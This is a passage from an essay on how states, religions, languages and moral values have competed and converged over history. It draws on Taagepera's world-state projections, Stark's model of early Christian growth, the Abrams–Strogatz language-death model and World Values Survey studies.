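| Late 12th century | Jurchen empire (northern China) | 2% |
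| 13th century | Mongol empire | 18% |
| 1925 | British Empire | 26% |

Taagepera fitted a curve to 5,000 years of such data. On average, the effective number by area halved about every 365 years. If that trend continued, the number would reach 1, meaning a single world state, around the year 3800. The curve for population reaches 1 around 4300. Earlier researchers had expected a world state much sooner. In 1967 Raoul Naroll gave it an even chance by about 2200, and in 1978 Carneiro projected it for about 2300. By 2005 Carneiro would say only that it might take hundreds or maybe thousands of years.

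Taagepera returned to the question with Miroslav Nemčok in the 2024 book. Its chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* gives a combined date of 4600, and *How Top States Have Become Larger* gives one of about 5000. There they consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000, and in both chapters they warn that projections are not predictions. The combined date in the 1997 study was about 4000, so reworking the same long trend has moved the date 600 to 1,000 years later.

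The trend also may not continue. Many past empires set size records by absorbing nearly empty land, such as the Mongol steppe, the Canadian tundra and the Australian desert. Taagepera notes that almost none is left, so any new record holder would have to conquer other states or merge with them. The trend is also much weaker for people than for land. The effective number by population had already fallen to about 5 around AD 100, with no lasting fall since. *More People, Fewer States* reports that the most populous empire's share of both people and land has been falling since 1800.

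### Break-ups and returns

Large states don't last long. Taagepera found that the median large state spent 130 years above half its peak size, and that this figure hasn't changed in 5,000 years. If every large state had the same chance of falling below half its peak in any given year, only about one in 200 would stay above that level for 1,000 years. The effective number of states by area reached its lowest point, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its height. It had risen to 19 by 1990, and the Soviet collapse raised it to 24. Naroll's forecast had assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union.

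Conquered states can also come back. Korea, Cambodia and Fiji all disappeared as independent states and later returned. A 2025 book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, reviewed in Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, counts about 219 states in 1820. A widely used dataset has only 23 for that year, because it includes only states that hosted senior diplomats from both Britain and France. On Butcher and Griffiths's count, the number fell as Europeans colonised other continents. Their 2020 article, *States and their international relations since 1816*, identifies 482 states that existed at some point in the two centuries after 1816, more than twice as many as exist now.

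A conquered people usually survives and may remember its independence, so conquered states have often re-emerged. *Global State Formation* argues that each leading power of the modern era, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, has been larger than the last, and that decolonisation only masks this long trend. But none of the three ever ruled most of the world, and the first two lost their empires.

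Early size was a poor guide to later size. Assadi notes that someone in AD 600 wondering whether one state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Persia with the Byzantine Empire. Within about a century, followers of Islam, which did not exist in 600, had taken all of Persia and much of the Byzantine Empire. The Mongols were also a minor power a generation before they built the largest empire the world had seen.

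China is the great exception. According to Taagepera, the territory of present-day China has held more than a quarter of humanity for most of the time since 400 BC. Its share was 37 per cent in 1800 and 21 per cent in 1995. But these are shares for a territory, which has often been divided and has had many dynasties and several official doctrines. The aims of any particular Chinese ruler in 400 BC probably did not last as well as the territory's share of the population.

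### From a thousand Christians to half an empire

Early Christianity is the best-known case of a tiny group that won. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent every decade. Peter Turchin explains that the model treats conversion as spreading from person to person, so more Christians make more converts. The table gives the results, with shares based on a Roman population of 60 million.

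| Year | Christians | Share of the empire |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56% |

At the same rate there would have been 66 million Christians by 370, more than the entire population.

The historian Keith Hopkins liked the curve but didn't treat it as fact. In *Christian Number and Its Implications* (1998), he compares it to goalposts, which stand in an arbitrary place but are useful for measuring the game. The starting figure and the usual estimate for AD 300, about a tenth of the empire, are both guesses, and the growth rate is calculated from them. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman calculates that Christianity would have had to grow by 56 per cent a decade to go from about 20 followers soon after Jesus's death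 to six million by 312. In all the versions, a very small group grew very fast for a long time.

Christianity must have had a real advantage, at least in that place and period, because luck can't easily explain how fast it grew. If groups gained and lost followers one at a time at even odds, growing from 1,000 people to more than half the empire would typically take millions of generations, but Christianity did it in about 12. Its small start is weaker evidence against luck. In a fair contest for followers, 1,000 people out of 60 million would have a one in 60,000 chance of taking over, but pagans were divided among a great many cults, so any group that took over would probably have started small.

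Part of this advantage was that the Roman government ignored Christianity for so long. Hopkins argues that for most of the first three centuries there were too few Christians to be worth persecuting systematically. He estimates that for a century after Jesus's death, the movement had between a few dozen and 200 literate men at any one time. Empire-wide persecution began only in 250, when Christians were about 2 per cent of the population on Stark's curve, and by then the religion was too well established to stamp out. Stark says in University of Washington Magazine's *UW professor hailed for his 'masterpiece of historical sociology'* that the Romans would have crushed Christianity without mercy if they had seen it as a political threat. The second great phase of growth came after the emperor Constantine converted, when the state was on the Christians' side.

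Most versions of Christianity did not share in this success. Hopkins reports that three ancient authors listed 80, 88 and more than 150 heresies, and some of the people listed considered themselves the only true Christians. Nearly all of these groups have disappeared. They began in the same century or two as the winning church, spread through the same cities and appealed to many of the same people, so even an observer in AD 100 who knew that Christianity would win would have had to guess which version.

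The winning church also split. Several eastern churches broke away after a council in 451, Rome and Constantinople separated in the eleventh century, and Protestants left in the sixteenth. Judaism survived, and Islam replaced Christianity as the main religion of Egypt, Syria and Anatolia. The Pew Research Center estimates that in 2020 Christians made up 29 per cent of the world's population, Muslims 26 per cent, people with no religion 24 per cent and Hindus 15 per cent. By Taagepera's formula, the effective number of sides is about four, even if all Christians count as one. Several sides therefore hold large shares, but those shares have little to do with how many followers each had 2,000 years ago.

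### Destroying a religion by force

When the Pope's crusade against the Cathars ended in 1229, many of them still lived in southern France. The Church then set up a permanent inquisition, whose officials questioned whole villages, kept written records and used each confession to find more suspects. The authorities burned the last known Cathar preacher in the region, Guillaume Bélibaste, in 1321, more than a century after the crusade began.

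Eliminating the Cathars took several generations, even though they were a small minority concentrated in one region and their opponents included the French crown and a church that was present in almost every village in western Europe. Roman officials had no comparable organisation when they turned against the Christians, and their empire-wide persecutions lasted only a few years at a time. Force can eliminate a value system, but doing so seems to require a large advantage and a long effort, and few rulers have had both.

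### When two languages compete

Languages are easier to study than creeds because censuses often record who speaks what. In *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz considered a region where everyone speaks one of two languages. People switch to a language more readily if it has higher status, meaning better social and economic opportunities, and if more people already speak it. If x is the first language's share of speakers and s is its status, between 0 and 1, the share changes at the rate

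dx/dt = c[(1 − x)s·x^a − x(1 − s)(1 − x)^a]

The first part of the formula is the flow of people into the language, and the second is the flow out. The constant c sets the speed, and a sets how strongly a language's existing speakers attract new ones. If a is 1, the formula becomes the replicator equation, and the language with higher status wins from any starting share. If a is above 1, one language still dies out, but the lower-status language can survive if its starting share is large enough.

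Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to records of declining languages in 42 regions, including Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua, an Andean language. The average value of a was 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At that average, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Status of the language | Starting share it needs to win |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
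| 0.7 | 6% |

In the model, when two languages have equal status, the one that starts with more speakers ends up with all of them. The model has no randomness, so even a starting share of 51 per cent guarantees this outcome. A moderate difference in status can outweigh a very large difference in numbers, which would explain how the language of a few officials and merchants can replace that of a whole countryside.

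Abrams and Strogatz chose languages that were already dying, so their data can't show that one language must always die. A sample of stable bilingual regions might have given a very different value of a. If a were 0.5, a language with a status of 0.4 would settle at 31 per cent of speakers, whatever its starting share. They also recognised that governments can intervene, as in Quebec, where laws, schools and advertising had raised the status of French. They found that both languages can survive in their model if the weaker one's status rises as it loses speakers.

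Other researchers found more ways for both languages to survive. Marco Patriarca and Teemu Leppänen (2004), in *Modeling language competition*, divided the territory into two zones, each favouring a different language. Both languages lasted, each mainly in its own zone. Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added bilingual speakers to the model. They applied it to Galician and Spanish in north-western Spain and found that two languages can coexist indefinitely if they are similar enough for many people to be bilingual.

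The history of languages includes both complete replacement and long coexistence. Latin completely replaced Gaulish and Etruscan, but Basque, which was spoken before the Romans arrived, still has hundreds of thousands of speakers around the western Pyrenees. Latin itself then split into French, Spanish, Italian and other languages whose speakers can no longer easily understand one another. People today speak roughly 7,000 languages, but more than half of the world's population speaks one of about two dozen. Many of the rest may disappear within a few generations because children in many places no longer learn them. That would leave far fewer languages, but many large ones would remain.

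### Are moral attitudes converging?

A language or a state can spread without changing what people care about. The World Values Survey measures people's attitudes more directly than the spread of languages or states does. Since 1981 it has asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national averages moved further apart. The gap grew most on questions about tolerance and self-expression, and mainly between rich Western countries and everyone else. Within regions, though, neighbouring countries became more alike. This pattern looks more like several lasting blocs than one emerging winner.

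Countries can all change in the same direction and still grow further apart. If acceptance of divorce rises from 20 to 70 per cent in one country and from 10 to 20 per cent in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 50. The second country could still be on the same path and catch up later. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) found some evidence for both a shared path and lasting differences in surveys from 65 societies. Economic development tended to make people more tolerant and trusting, but historically Protestant, Orthodox, Confucian and other societies remained distinct even after allowing for income.

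The evidence of convergence is clearer inside the European Union. Plamen Akaliyski (2019), in *United in diversity?*, found that the longer a country had been a member, the closer its values were to those of the founding countries. New members' values had moved towards those of old members since the early 1990s. But after 2008, values in European countries outside the process of integration moved away from those of members. Shared institutions may therefore bring values together within a bloc while values in different blocs diverge.

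Comparing national averages also gives small countries the same weight as large ones, and populations grow at different rates. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each, and 80 per cent of people in the first and 20 per cent in the second hold a liberal view, so that half of their combined population holds it. If support rises to 85 and 30 per cent while the second country's population triples, the combined share falls to 44 per cent, although the view has gained ground in both countries. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart described a similar effect in *Sacred and Secular* (2004): rich societies were becoming less religious, but the world as a whole was becoming more religious because religious societies had so many more children.

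Forty years of surveys is a short record for judging long-run contests between value systems. Surveys also count everyone equally, whereas a billionaire or a dictator has far more influence over the future than an ordinary respondent. The answers concern matters such as divorce and obedience in children, rather than how people would use the resources of a galaxy.

### How far the past is a guide

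People write far more about movements that succeeded than about ones that failed. Suppose 1,000 sects each start with 1,000 members, and after a few centuries 999 have vanished and one has a million. Anyone who read only the survivor's history would conclude that small groups tend to grow enormously. But the average across all 1,000 sects is still 1,000 members, as in a fair contest. To learn whether small sides do better or worse than their starting shares would predict, historians would need records of the failures, and most of the failures left none.

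The three kinds of contest also overlap. When Spain conquered Mexico and Peru, its rule, Catholicism and the Spanish language all spread together. The Caliphate spread both Islam and Arabic, and Roman emperors' support accounted for much of Christianity's later growth. Adding up the cases from each list would count the same few victories several times.

The fact that no state has ever ruled the whole world is equally hard to interpret. Suppose a world state had the same chance of forming every year. If that chance were 0.06 per cent, the probability of going 5,000 years without one would be about one in 20, but the probability of one forming in the next 1,000 years would still be 45 per cent. Assadi adds that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world state. If only the years since the telegraph count, the record is less than 200 years long. With a yearly chance of 1.6 per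 cent, the probability of no world state forming in that time would also be about one in 20, and one would be likely to form within the next century.

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill also argues that constant change in the past is weak evidence that change will continue forever. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. He thinks events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

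Values have kept changing partly because people die. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and he wonders whether moral progress works the same way. Much of the change in the surveys probably did come from younger generations replacing older ones, since young people answer many of the questions differently from their grandparents. If the adults of 1981 could have lived forever, or chosen their children's values exactly, the answers in 2022 might have been much closer to theirs.
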